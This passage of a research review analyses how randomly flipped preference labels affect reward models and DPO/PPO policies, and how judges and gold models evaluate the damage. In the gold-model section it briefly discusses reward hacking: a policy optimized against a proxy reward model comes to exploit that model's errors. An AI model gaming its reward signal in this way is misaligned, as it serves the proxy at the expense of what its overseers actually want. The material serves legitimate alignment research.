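Afsharrad and colleagues report that performance at 25% replacement matches the noise-free baseline, although the average is 3.9 points lower. Some of that difference may be chance. In separate runs, they moved ratings up or down by one level, which can create or remove a tie but never reverses a preference. Averages in those runs ranged from 80.8% to 84.6%. The 80.4% average at 25% replacement is just below that range, while 75.7% is well below it. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, the average was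 65.4% without noise, 65.5% at 25% replacement and 62.9% at 50%. These results may not carry over to ordinary reward models, because ratings of strength contain more information than a plain choice and the noise tests covered only the new method.

The table below puts the three sets of results on the same scale, using reversal rates for Afsharrad and colleagues and held-out accuracy for Duan and colleagues.

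| Experiment | Flip rate | Accuracy | Percent of peak kept | Gain over chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, DeBERTa | 10% | 67.4% → 66.5% | 99% | 95% |
| Wu, DeBERTa | 20% | 67.4% → 64.9% | 96% | 86% |
| Wu, DeBERTa | 30% | 67.4% → 62.9% | 93% | 74% |
| Duan and colleagues, first-generation Gemma, 40,000 pairs | 25% | 68.8% → 66.0% | 96% | 85% |
| Duan and colleagues, second-generation Gemma, 400,000 pairs | 25% | 76.6% → 74.5% | 97% | 92% |
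| Afsharrad and colleagues, RewardBench | about 11% | 84.3% → 80.4% | 95% | 89% |
| Afsharrad and colleagues, RewardBench | about 21% | 84.3% → 75.7% | 90% | 75% |
| Afsharrad and colleagues, RewardBench | about 32% | 84.3% → 72.2% | 86% | 65% |

Reward models can fairly be called robust at flip rates of about 10%, where they keep roughly nine-tenths or more of their accuracy gain. That description is harder to defend at 30%, where they lose a quarter to a third of the gain, though a model that copied the flipped labels would lose considerably more.

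### Datasets and benchmark categories

In experiments by Shen and colleagues, the drop in accuracy differed clearly between datasets. At a 30% flip rate, accuracy averaged over the four models was 94% of its peak on both UltraFeedback and LMSYS, 91% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 88% on HH-RLHF.

Differences in baseline noise don't consistently explain why flips do more harm on some datasets than on others. Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF has more baseline noise, because flips made models trained on it uncertain sooner. But flips also made models trained on LMSYS uncertain sooner, and their accuracy held up well. Pan and colleagues estimate the noise at 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, yet flips did more harm on PKU-SafeRLHF.

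Redundancy explains the PKU-SafeRLHF result better. Shen and colleagues found that a reward model needs at least half of that dataset to reach 95% of its peak accuracy, but only 10 to 25% of HH-RLHF. Flipping 30% of the labels leaves about as much information as 16% of the original dataset, so accuracy should fall more on a less redundant dataset. By the same reasoning, models trained on HH-RLHF should have kept around 95% of their peak accuracy, but they kept less. This may be because HH-RLHF contains many more pairs of similar responses than the other datasets, partly because related language models wrote both responses. Similarly worded responses can still differ in quality, but a clear difference is less likely.

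Close pairs could also explain why some benchmark categories hold up better than others. With 25% of ratings replaced, Afsharrad and colleagues' model kept 97% of its gain over chance on Chat and Safety, but only 78% on Chat Hard and 73% on Reasoning. Shen and colleagues also found little change on Chat and Safety until they flipped 40% of the labels. But when Duan and colleagues flipped a quarter of the 40,000 labels, the second-generation Gemma model lost 8.5 points on Safety.

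Reasoning scores are too erratic to support firm conclusions. In that same experiment, the Reasoning score fell from 75% to 53%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the model's 8.2-point loss on the RewardBench average. The first-generation model trained on 400,000 pairs scored higher on Reasoning with flipped labels (71.9%) than with the original ones (65.3%). The model that Afsharrad and colleagues trained on entirely random ratings still scored 66.8%.

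Accuracy in some categories looks stable only because it was low to begin with. On the coding questions in RM-Bench, Afsharrad and colleagues measured 51.5% accuracy without noise and 50.0% with half the ratings replaced. Shen and colleagues had the same problem with Chat Hard and Reasoning, where most of their models were too weak from the start for the effect of the flips to be visible.

### Model size

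The experiments give conflicting results on whether larger reward models are less affected by flipped labels. Wu concludes that size helps, because halving the average reward margin took about twice as many flips for Gemma-2-2B as for DeBERTa. That result concerns margins and doesn't establish that Gemma's accuracy fell less. The two models also differ in architecture and in what they learned before reward training, so size may not be the cause.

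In Shen and colleagues' results, TinyLlama kept a larger percentage of its peak accuracy than the smaller OPT-350m on all four datasets, but the much larger Llama 2 base model kept less than TinyLlama on all four. A larger model may also start from a higher peak, so it can lose more accuracy without ending up less accurate than a smaller one. For example, if the Llama 2 base model peaked at 71% on HH-RLHF and OPT-350m at 63%, both would end up at about 56% after the flips.

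Earlier training may matter as much as size. The chat and base versions of Llama 2 have the same number of parameters, but on HH-RLHF the chat version kept 93% of its peak, while the base version kept 79%. Meta had already trained the chat version on human preferences, including part of HH-RLHF, so it had probably learned from some of these comparisons with their original labels. The chat version also did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, but not on LMSYS, and the two were almost equal on UltraFeedback.

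A larger reward model could plausibly lose either more or less accuracy to flipped labels than a smaller one. It can memorize more individual labels, including wrong ones, but it may also start with a better internal separation between good and bad responses, which Im and Li found helpful. Researchers would need to train several sizes from one model family on the same chat data, and repeat each run, to tell these effects apart. The largest reward model in the experiments described here has 8 billion parameters, whereas Wu puts the typical production reward model at 7 to 70 billion or more.

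## What damage to a reward model does accuracy not show?

Flipped labels shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores and change which response scores higher in many pairs. Pairwise accuracy doesn't show the smaller gaps. It also doesn't show most of the changed rankings, because the pairs that become wrong and the pairs that become right largely cancel out. If all the gaps shrink by the same factor, developers can restore them by rescaling the scores, but rescaling can't correct a changed ranking.

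### How fast the margins shrink

Wu measured the average reward margin on the HH-RLHF test pairs at each flip rate and fitted a falling S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the results:

$$m(s) = \frac{m_0}{1 + e^{k(s - s_{50})}}.$$

Here $s$ is the flip rate, $m_0$ is the average margin with the original labels, and $k$ sets how steeply the curve falls. At $s = s_{50}$ the denominator is 2, so the margin is half of $m_0$. Wu fixed $m_0$ at its measured value and fitted $s_{50}$ separately for each random seed. The fitted values averaged 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 3.2 percentage points.

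The estimated halving point is less certain for Gemma than for DeBERTa. DeBERTa's lies between 10 and 20%, and Wu tested both. Gemma's lies between 30 and 50%, and Wu trained no models at 40%, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

The shrinkage formula gives a benchmark for both figures. A reward model that learned the flipped probabilities exactly would lose half of its margin at a flip rate of 8% on pairs where annotators prefer one response 99% of the time. The margin would halve at 19% for a 90% preference and at 25% for a nearly even one. DeBERTa's result is within this range. Gemma's margins shrank more slowly than such a model's would, and Wu does not explain why. Perhaps a single pass through the data was too short for the margins to reach the sizes that the labels imply.

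Flipping labels made the reward model less confident. With the original labels, 39% of its predictions on the test pairs were both correct and highly confident. At a 50% flip rate, almost none were, but the share of highly confident errors had not grown, as the theory predicts for uniform flips.

### Why flipped labels can improve calibration

As the margins shrink, the predicted probabilities move closer to 50%, which can make them more realistic. A reward model is well calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives the first response, say, an 80% chance of being better, that response is better 80% of the time. Researchers compute the expected calibration error by grouping similar predictions, measuring the gap between the average prediction and the actual frequency in each group, and averaging those gaps, weighted by group size.

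Shen and colleagues measured this error on RewardBench for reward models trained on UltraFeedback. It was 0.183 with the original labels and 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. They included every test pair in both orders. If the better response always came first, any prediction above 50% would automatically be correct, and the measure would make little sense.

Calibration improved because the reward models were overconfident to begin with. Suppose a model gives its preferred responses an average probability of 93% but is right only 75% of the time, a gap of 18 points. If flipped labels lower its confidence to 80% and its accuracy to 72%, the gap falls to 8 points, although the model makes more mistakes.

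The loss function shows where the lower confidence comes from. If the original label favors a response with margin $m$, and the label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the average loss on the pair is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

This is the same loss as in label smoothing, a standard technique for reducing overconfidence. The second term penalizes very large margins, and the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is $1-\varepsilon$.

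Flips would worsen the calibration of a model that was well calibrated at the start. At a 30% flip rate, it would learn to predict a 66% preference for a response that annotators prefer 90% of the time. Shen and colleagues point out that a model can also reach zero calibration error without distinguishing better responses from worse ones, by always predicting the average label, which in their test is 50% for every pair. They still recommend that researchers publish the calibration error of reward models trained on new preference datasets. If researchers publish it without accuracy, a dataset with noisier labels could look better.

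### Is a smaller margin harmful?

Suppose that flips simply halved every score. Best-of-$n$ would keep exactly the same responses, because it uses only their order. PPO balances the scores against the KL penalty, so the size of the scores matters:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12 r\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}[r] - 2\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big).$$

Halving the scores therefore changes the best policy in the same way as doubling the penalty $\beta$. If two responses start out equally likely, their scores differ by 2, and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy writes the better response 88% of the time when choosing between the two. With halved scores, that falls to 73%. A developer can undo this by halving $\beta$ as well. Normalizing the scores to a standard scale also works, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as common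 practice when comparing reward models.

Small differences between scores can also slow training if nobody rescales the scores. Razin and colleagues measure these differences by reward variance, the variance of the scores across responses that the policy is likely to write. They prove that as this variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of $-1/3$. Halving every score cuts the variance to a quarter, which raises this lower bound on training time by a factor of about 1.6.

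Flipped labels shrink the score margins of strong preferences more than those of weak ones, and rescaling the scores cannot fully correct this. Suppose 20% of the labels are flipped, and a developer then multiplies all the scores so that a 60% preference, where one response is preferred 60% of the time, regains its original margin of 0.41. A 90% preference then has a margin of 1.76 instead of 2.20, and a 99% preference has 2.27 instead of 4.60. The responses keep their order, but a policy trained with PPO gets relatively little extra reward for an excellent response over a good one. Rescaling also enlarges any random errors in the scores.

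| Change in the scores | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-$n$ | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every score halves | No change | No change | Same as doubling the KL penalty, and reversible |
| Large margins shrink more than small ones, but the order stays the same | No change | No change | Weaker push toward the best responses, only partly reversible |
| Some responses change places | Falls only if new errors outnumber new correct answers | May select different responses | May favor different responses |

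The evidence on how much score gaps matter in practice is mixed. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models and treated a separate reward model's scores as the true reward. One reward model that ranked every pair correctly, but had deliberately small gaps between its scores, improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59 to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement, while accuracy had a negative correlation. With longer training, however, the less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner. The correlations come from only seven sources of reward, including the one with deliberately small gaps, and none of the differences between them came from flipped labels.

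LMArena, the organization behind Chatbot Arena, found accuracy more useful than Razin and colleagues did. Its *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* compared measures of reward model quality with people's preferences for the language models tuned on those reward models. Accuracy predicted the preferences best, though measures of confidence and separation had some predictive power. The training method may explain the difference. LMArena trained its policies with DPO, which uses only the order of two responses' scores, not the size of the gap between them. Razin and colleagues used a reinforcement learning method related to PPO, in which a larger gap has a larger effect.

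### Choices that change

Changes in ranking are more worrying than smaller margins because they can affect every training method. Wu compared the choices of each DeBERTa reward model with those of a model trained on the original labels. The choices differed on 11.3% of test pairs at a 10% flip rate, 20.4% at 30%, and 43.7% at 50%.

Together with the loss of accuracy, these figures show how many changes made the model wrong and how many made it right. At a 10% flip rate, 11.3% of pairs changed and accuracy fell by 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. The table gives rounded figures.

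| Flip rate | Accuracy lost | Choices that differ from the clean model's | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% | 31% | 13% |

A 10% flip rate thus came with about twelve times as many changed choices as the drop in accuracy suggests. The flips may not have caused all of these changes, because two models trained on identical labels with different random seeds would also disagree on some pairs. Wu does not report how many. Many of the changes are probably on close pairs, where choosing the other response lowers quality only slightly. Best-of-$n$ is a useful check on how much the changes matter, because any loss of quality there must come from the ranking.

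At a 50% flip rate, where the labels are uninformative, two unrelated models should disagree on half of the pairs. The measured disagreement was 44%, so the models still had something in common. They started from the same pretrained network, and both may have favored the same feature in responses, such as length.

### A stronger link with length

Wu calculated the Pearson correlation between length in characters and score across all 17,104 test responses. This correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% or 20% of the labels flipped, and 0.29 with 30% flipped.

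Wu's main text says the correlation between length and score grows from 0.16 to 0.39 at a 50% flip rate, but those numbers come from two different measures. The 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which compares only the ranks of the lengths and scores. The appendix reports that at 50% the Spearman correlation is at its highest, while the Pearson correlation drops to 0.15 because the scores cluster around zero. The rise from 0.16 to 0.29 is therefore a fairer measure of the growth. A Spearman correlation of 0.39 is also not unusual for HH-RLHF. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), which proposes a way to reduce length bias, reports values of 0.18, 0.26 and 0.39 for three ordinary reward models on that dataset's evaluation data.

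Wu concludes that a reward model trained on pure noise ranks responses by length. The model cannot have learned this from the labels, because flipping half of them at random removes any link between length and the recorded choice. The tendency more likely comes from pretraining or the model's starting weights.

This correlation is also calculated across responses to different prompts, so it is unclear how much it would affect a policy. Suppose questions about history get long answers and high scores, while greetings get short answers and low scores. Length and score would then be correlated even if length had no effect on how the reward model ranked two answers to the same question. A better test would be to count how often the longer response in each pair gets the higher score.

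### Tests that detect flipped labels

Developers with a clean model for comparison can detect moderate flip rates from right and wrong answers alone. McNemar's test uses only the test pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally accurate, each should be right on about half of these pairs. With Wu's average results at a 10% flip rate, the clean model would be right on about 520 of them and the other model on about 445. Equally accurate models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. Wu ran the test on 25 combinations of seeds at each flip rate and found a difference in 64% of them at 10% and in all of them at 20% and above.

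McNemar's test cannot identify why two models differ in accuracy. Two clean models trained with different seeds may also differ, and Wu does not report how often the test would raise a false alarm for such pairs.

A test that uses several models per flip rate handles this better. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* to check whether two sets of comparisons come from the same underlying probabilities, for example the results of a football league in two different seasons. The test does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, but it needs more than one comparison of each pair from each source. With only one, a disagreement could mean that the sources have opposite preferences or that both are choosing at random.

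Wu treated the five DeBERTa models at each flip rate as five judges of every test pair. The test statistic, which should average zero if flips make no difference, was 97 at a 10% flip rate, 327 at 20%, 616 at 30% and 1,989 at 50%. All four values were significant at the 1% level. This suggests that different seeds alone don't explain the changed choices at a 10% flip rate.

Wu also reports the effect size of the fall in margins (the average fall divided by its standard deviation across test pairs). It was 0.36 at a 10% flip rate, conventionally between small and medium, and 0.45 at 50%. But effect size cannot distinguish damage from harmless shrinkage. If every margin shrank by the same proportion, the average fall and its standard deviation would change by the same factor, so the effect size would be the same whether the margins lost 1% or 99% of their size. This helps explain why the effect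 size rose only from 0.42 to 0.45 between flip rates of 20% and 50%, while accuracy fell by another 15 points.

All of these tests need at least one model trained on cleaner labels, and the multi-seed test needs several, but developers rarely have a cleaner copy of their dataset. McNemar's test detects the corruption using only correct and incorrect choices, so Wu overstates the problem by calling it "invisible to pairwise accuracy". But a developer with a single accuracy figure has no clean result to compare it with. If the figure is 65% on HH-RLHF, the developer cannot tell whether the test pairs are hard or a fifth of the training labels have been flipped.

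## How do researchers tell that a policy has become worse?

Researchers can test a reward model on pairs that people have already labeled. A policy is harder to test because it writes new responses, which nobody has compared. In most label-flipping experiments, a gold reward model or an AI judge compares these responses, and people do so only occasionally. The resulting win rate depends on the judge and the policy used for comparison, as well as on the damage from the flipped labels.

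### The gold reward model design

A gold reward model stands in for human preferences, usually both when researchers make the training labels and when they evaluate the policy. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced this design in a 2023 study of reward hacking. Gao and colleagues, a separate group at Google, adapted it to measure the effect of wrong labels in two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying in a dialogue. Their procedure for uniform flips had five steps:

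1. They trained a model with 11 billion parameters on each task's human preference pairs and took its scores as the truth.
2. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from a much smaller starting policy and grouped them at random into four pairs. In each pair, the response with the higher gold score became the chosen one.
3. They flipped a set share of these labels.
4. They trained the starting policy on the altered pairs with DPO.
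5. The trained policy and the starting policy each answered new prompts, and the gold model scored both answers to determine the win rate.

The researchers can also make label errors more likely when the two responses in a pair have similar gold scores.

PPO and best-of-$n$ need a reward model trained on the labels. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had a gold model label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, flipped 25% of the labels in one version of the dataset, and trained smaller proxy reward models on the data. They then optimized the policy against the proxy's scores and used the gold model only to evaluate it. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same setup with newer models.

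| Experiment | Gold model | Models trained on its labels | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 11 billion parameters | The policy itself | 770 million |
| Coste and colleagues | 7 billion | Proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Dai and colleagues | 8 billion | Proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion | 7 billion |

The gold model is deliberately larger than the proxies. Coste and colleagues explain that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully, and that the size difference is meant to recreate this difficulty.

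Their main results are average gold scores, which can conflict with win rates. A policy that improves slightly on 90% of prompts and gets much worse on the other 10% has a win rate of 90%, but its average score may fall. However, average scores have no natural unit, so a one-point drop may be a larger decline in one experiment than in another.

An average score also lets researchers follow a policy as optimization proceeds. They plot it against the KL divergence from the starting policy, which for best-of-$n$ has a standard formula:

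$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Keeping the best of 64 responses gives a divergence of 3.2. Keeping the best of 12,500, the most that Coste and colleagues tried, gives 8.4. If the proxy score keeps rising as the divergence grows while the gold score falls, the policy has begun to exploit the proxy's errors.

### AI judges and human raters

When the labels come from an existing dataset, there is no gold model to score the policy, so researchers need an outside judge. They can prompt a language model to pick the better of two responses. For AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues built 13 such judges, five from GPT-4 and the others from two earlier OpenAI models. They shuffled the order of the two responses because the judges often picked whichever came first. They randomly flipped some of the judges' choices when producing training data, but not when evaluating policies.

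A separate reward model can also serve as the judge. Luo and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters, to compare responses to 2,000 prompts, and they counted ties as half a win. Such a model scores each response separately, so the order of the responses doesn't affect the result.

Human raters are the most direct check, but they are expensive. Dubois and colleagues recruited 34 crowd workers, kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time, and paid $242 to evaluate one policy on 805 prompts. The same evaluation cost about $10 with their simulated judges. Gao and colleagues tested two tasks, three kinds of noise and ten noise rates, with at least five repeats of each combination, so they had at least 300 policies to evaluate. At $242 per policy, human evaluation would have cost more than $72,000.

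It is also worth checking whether a "human evaluation" involved people, because Dai and colleagues use the term for an experiment that used GPT-4o in their place.

### How often judges agree with people

Dubois and colleagues compared their judges with the majority vote of three human raters. The judges agreed with the majority on 65% of pairs, and another person agreed with it on 66%. With one of the prompts, GPT-4 agreed with it on 68%.

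The judges disagreed with the majority of three people on 35% of pairs, but the majority was probably wrong on some of those pairs. Suppose each person picks the better response with the same probability, independently of the others. An agreement rate of 66% then implies that one person is right about 74% of the time and the majority about 83% of the time. The judges would be right about 73% of the time, and even a perfect judge would agree with the majority on only 83% of pairs. These estimates are rough because people's errors probably cluster on hard pairs.

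Agreement also varies with the task. In earlier studies compiled by Gao and colleagues, AI annotators disagreed with the reference labels on 22% of summary pairs, 28 to 30% of pairs from Anthropic's dataset, and about 41% of pairs from a Meta dataset. Reward models had error rates of 21 to 37% against reference labels.

A judge that is unreliable on single pairs can still rank policies well, since random errors average out over hundreds of prompts. Across the systems that Dubois and colleagues compared, the rankings from simulated and human feedback had a correlation of 0.98. But the systems' human win rates ranged from 6.5% to 69.8%, so most were easy to tell apart. The simulated judges were less dependable when policies differed by only a few points, as they often do in label-flipping experiments. Of two models fine-tuned on different amounts of demonstration data, people preferred the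 one with less data (44.3% against 40.7%), while the simulated judges preferred the one with more (39.2% against 36.7%).

Simulated judges matched people more closely on the ranking of models than on the size of their win rates. Against the reference answers, GPT-4 won 79% with simulated judges and 70% with people. Most of the human win rates were closer to 50%, as we would expect if people made more random errors than the simulated judges. Random errors can't fully explain the differences, because LLaMA 7B, a model with no instruction training, won 11% with simulated judges and 6.5% with people, which is further from 50%.

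All of this describes judges from 2023, so the 65% figure shouldn't be applied to GPT-4o or Skywork-Reward-V2. High accuracy on a newer preference dataset may not mean that a model agrees with people. For example, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model that matched 82.9% of held-out labels in UltraFeedback, but AI models produced those labels.

### Which policy to compare with

A policy's win rate can vary widely depending on its opponent. Dai and colleagues compared one DPO policy with three others. It won 65.9% of comparisons with its starting model, 62.3% with a PPO policy, and 26.3% with a policy trained by their own method.

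In label-flipping experiments, the meaning of a 50% win rate depends on the comparison policy. Gao and colleagues compared each policy with the starting policy, so 50% meant that preference training had not improved the policy. Luo and colleagues used DPO policies trained on the original labels, so 50% meant that the flips had done no harm. Dubois and colleagues used Davinci003's answers as a fixed reference, so 50% meant only that a policy was about as good as Davinci003.

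The comparison policy also affects how large the damage looks. Suppose that flipped labels lower a policy's win rate against its starting policy from 80% to 70%. If win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model, this is a fall of 0.54 in log-odds, and the same fall produces different drops against other opponents:

| Comparison policy | Trained on original labels | Trained on flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
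| Starting policy | 80% | 70% |
| Policy trained on the original labels | 50% | 37% |
| Strong reference answers | 30% | 20% |
| Very weak policy | 98% | 97% |

A very weak opponent hides nearly all of the damage, because the policy still beats it almost every time.

The comparison policy's training time also matters. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, DPO policies trained on the original labels for one pass through the data had a win rate of only 37.8% against DPO policies trained on the same labels for two passes. Shorter training alone put them about 12 points below an even 50%. Luo and colleagues removed this difference from their main comparison by giving the policies equal training time. But flipped labels partly cancel the correct ones during training, so a policy trained on them may also learn more slowly, and some of its deficit might disappear with longer training.

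### Judge error and sampling error

Random judge errors pull a win rate toward 50%, in the same way that random flips shrink a preference. Suppose a policy's responses are truly better on 80% of prompts, and the judge picks the wrong response 20% of the time. The policy gets credit for 80% of its real wins and for 20% of its real losses:

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

A true win rate of 80% thus appears as 68%. If flipped labels then reduce the true win rate to 50%, the measured rate falls by 18 points instead of 30. With the error rate of about 27% estimated above for AlpacaFarm's judges, the measured rate would fall by about 14 points. A gold model makes no errors by its own standard, so experiments that use one can show larger drops than experiments with an AI judge for the same damage. Random errors do not change which policy is better on average, which is why Dubois and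 colleagues saw no need to add noise to their evaluations.

Sampling error comes from testing on a limited number of prompts. For a win rate $w$ measured on $n$ prompts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}.$$

For a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 3.5 points with 200 prompts and 1.1 points with 2,000. With the 805 prompts in AlpacaFarm it is 1.8 points, which matches the published uncertainties. The difference between two win rates is less certain. If two policies each answer 200 separate prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so a ten-point drop is only two standard errors. If the judge also makes random errors 20% of the time, detecting the same true difference takes about 2.8 times as many prompts.

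Results also vary between training runs. Win rates in the two-pass experiments by Luo and colleagues had standard deviations of 0.2 to 2.9 points across three random seeds. Gao and colleagues repeated each experiment five to ten times because of this variation. Testing a single policy on thousands of prompts can make the sampling error small, but the policy may still come from an unusually good or bad run.

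### When the judge shares the policy's faults

More prompts and seeds do not help if the judge's errors all favor the same kind of response. Suppose a judge picks the longer response regardless of quality on a fifth of prompts, and a policy's responses are longer than the comparison policy's 80% of the time. If the two policies are equally good, the measured win rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%. With 2,000 prompts, that is more than five standard errors above 50%.

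Length bias is a particular concern because flipped labels strengthened the link between length and score in Wu's reward models. A judge that also favors long responses could make the resulting policies look better than they are. In AlpacaFarm, keeping the best of 16 responses raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. Both the simulated judges and the crowd workers preferred longer responses, so using human raters does not fully solve the problem. ChatGPT won 61% of comparisons against the reference answers when its prompt asked for short responses, and 89% without that limit in an evaluation with slightly different judges. Some of the extra length may have been useful, so the gap can't be attributed to bias alone. Researchers can better guard against length bias by reporting response lengths and comparing responses of similar length, or by adjusting the win rate for length, as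 a later version of the AlpacaEval benchmark does.

Evaluation becomes circular when the same judge provides both the training labels and the final verdict. AlpacaFarm used the same simulated judges for both, apart from the flips. In their evaluation, PPO raised the win rate from 37% to 47%. But when people judged the best PPO policy trained on simulated labels, its win rate was 43%, no better than the starting model's 44%. PPO trained on human labels reached 55% with human raters, so the method could produce an improvement that people noticed. The simulated judges had rewarded changes that people did not value, and only a judge from outside the training process could reveal this.

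The gold reward model design is circular too, but deliberately. Using the same model to label and evaluate is fair for measuring how much flipped labels worsen a policy by the gold model's own standard. Applying the results to people is harder. Gao and colleagues trained their gold models on human labels that already contained mistakes. Random mistakes should largely average out, but if the annotators shared a bias toward long responses, the gold model would score long responses too highly. Dai and colleagues add that models judge more consistently than people do, which may make a gold model's preferences easier to learn. A larger gold model trained on the same labels wouldn't solve either problem. Checking some of the results with human raters would help with both, and a judge trained on different data would help with the shared bias.

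A copy of the proxy trained on the original labels is a cheaper substitute for a gold model. It exposes errors that come from the flips, but not errors that both copies make. Even Wu's models trained on uninformative labels shared some tendencies with the clean model. Such tendencies probably matter most on unfamiliar responses. In one PPO run, Dai and colleagues found that the proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons when the policy's response resembled the proxy's training data, but on only 58% when it did not. If a policy finds a strange kind of response that the proxy overrates, a clean copy may overrate it too and fail to show that the policy has become worse. The gold models used by Coste and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues are less likely to share the proxy's errors because they are larger and started from different pretrained networks.

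With DPO, researchers sometimes report the policy's pairwise accuracy instead of using a judge. A held-out pair counts as correct if training raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. This measures how the policy ranks responses it is given, which may be a poor guide to the responses it writes. Suppose training makes the chosen response half as likely and the rejected response a tenth as likely. The pair counts as correct even though the policy is now less likely to write the chosen response, and the lost probability has moved to other responses that nobody has checked.

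Luo and colleagues measured both accuracy and win rate at a 30% flip rate. Of the five methods they tested, a variant of DPO with label smoothing had the highest accuracy, 66.9%, but the lowest win rate, 29.9%. Their own method had an accuracy of 61.2% and a win rate of 55.1%. A single reward model judged the responses, so bias could account for part of the 25-point gap in win rates, but sampling error could not. To find out whether a policy has become worse, researchers need to have it write responses to new prompts and compare those.

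## Can ten points of label noise cost thirty points of win rate?

Ten more points of label noise can lower a policy's win rate by as much as thirty points, but only once more than 40% of its labels are wrong. Below 30% noise, the same increase lowers it by less than ten points. Both results come from the 2024 study by Gao and colleagues.

### How the experiment worked

Gao and colleagues used the gold reward model design from the previous section. The policy was T5-Large, a Google language model, and the gold model was T5-XXL, a much larger version. They used the Reddit TL;DR dataset for summarization and Anthropic-Helpful, a subset of HH-RLHF, for dialogue. They first fine-tuned the policy on example summaries for Reddit TL;DR and on the preferred responses for Anthropic-Helpful.

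If they used every training prompt, four pairs per prompt gave them about 370,000 pairs for TL;DR and 640,000 for Anthropic-Helpful. The gold model supplied all the labels, so the flip rate, which ranged from 5% to 50%, was also the total noise rate. They ran DPO with $\beta = 0.5$ and measured win rates against the starting policy.

### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues found that win rates fell as noise rose, on both tasks and with all three kinds of noise they tried. Up to a noise rate of 30%, each ten-point increase in noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. They give no figure for noise rates between 30% and 40%.

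The highest noise rate was 50%, so the thirty-point loss is the largest drop between 40% and 50% noise, the final step of the curve. The policy still beat its starting point on more than half of the prompts at 45% noise, but on fewer than half at 50%.

These statements also limit how much the earlier noise can have lowered the win rate. If the win rate fell 30 points to just under 50% over the last ten points of noise, it was just under 80% at a noise rate of 40%. A win rate cannot exceed 100%, so the first forty points of noise lowered it by little more than 20 points at most, less than the last ten did. If the final drop was 20 points, the first forty points of noise lowered the win rate by at most about 30.

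The win rate may also understate the early damage, as it does whenever the comparison policy is weak. In log-odds, a fall from 95% to 90% is almost four times as large as a fall from 55% to 50%. If the policies trained on nearly clean labels had very high win rates, this effect explains part of the flat stretch.

### Why the fall is steep at the end

Labels with 50% noise contain no information, so any gain the policy still gets from training at 40% noise must disappear over the next ten points. If that gain is large, win rate must fall steeply.

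An idealized case shows why so much of the gain survives until then. Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to write a better response and a worse one. The gold model always prefers the better one, so at a noise rate of $\varepsilon$ the better response receives the chosen label with probability $1-\varepsilon$. A policy that perfectly minimized the DPO loss would write the better response with odds of

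$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

to one. With $\beta = 0.5$ the exponent is 2, so 20% noise gives odds of 16 to one.

| Noise rate | Chance of writing the better response | Share of the gain over the starting policy kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 99% | 98% |
| 20% | 94% | 88% |
| 30% | 84% | 69% |
| 40% | 69% | 38% |
| 45% | 60% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |

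In this example, the first ten points of noise removed about 2% of the gain and the last ten removed 38%. The real loss was at least as concentrated in the last ten points. The policies could lose at most about 50 points of win rate before they were no better than their starting model, so a final drop of 20 to 30 points was roughly 40 to 60% of the gain, or more.

Limited data probably made the drop in win rate steeper at the highest noise rates, because preferences become much harder to estimate as noise nears 50%. The data multiplier $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ implies that 370,000 pairs are equivalent to at most about 15,000 correct ones at 40% noise and 3,700 at 45%. That is apparently still enough to improve a summarizer slightly. Gao and colleagues suggest that the benefit at high noise rates explains why developers still train on very noisy preferences.

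They also conclude from the result at 50% label noise that training on random preferences does harm. In theory it should do nothing, because the ideal DPO policy for random labels is the starting policy. In practice, a policy can fit some of the random labels and drift away from the text it learned to write, which would make it worse. But their win rate also counts ties as losses, so an unchanged policy would score a little under 50% if it sometimes wrote the same summary as the starting policy.

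### How the figure lost its range

The abstract of Gao and colleagues' paper gives the thirty-point drop as an example of how sensitive training can be to noise, but readers don't learn until the results that the example applies to noise rates above 40%.

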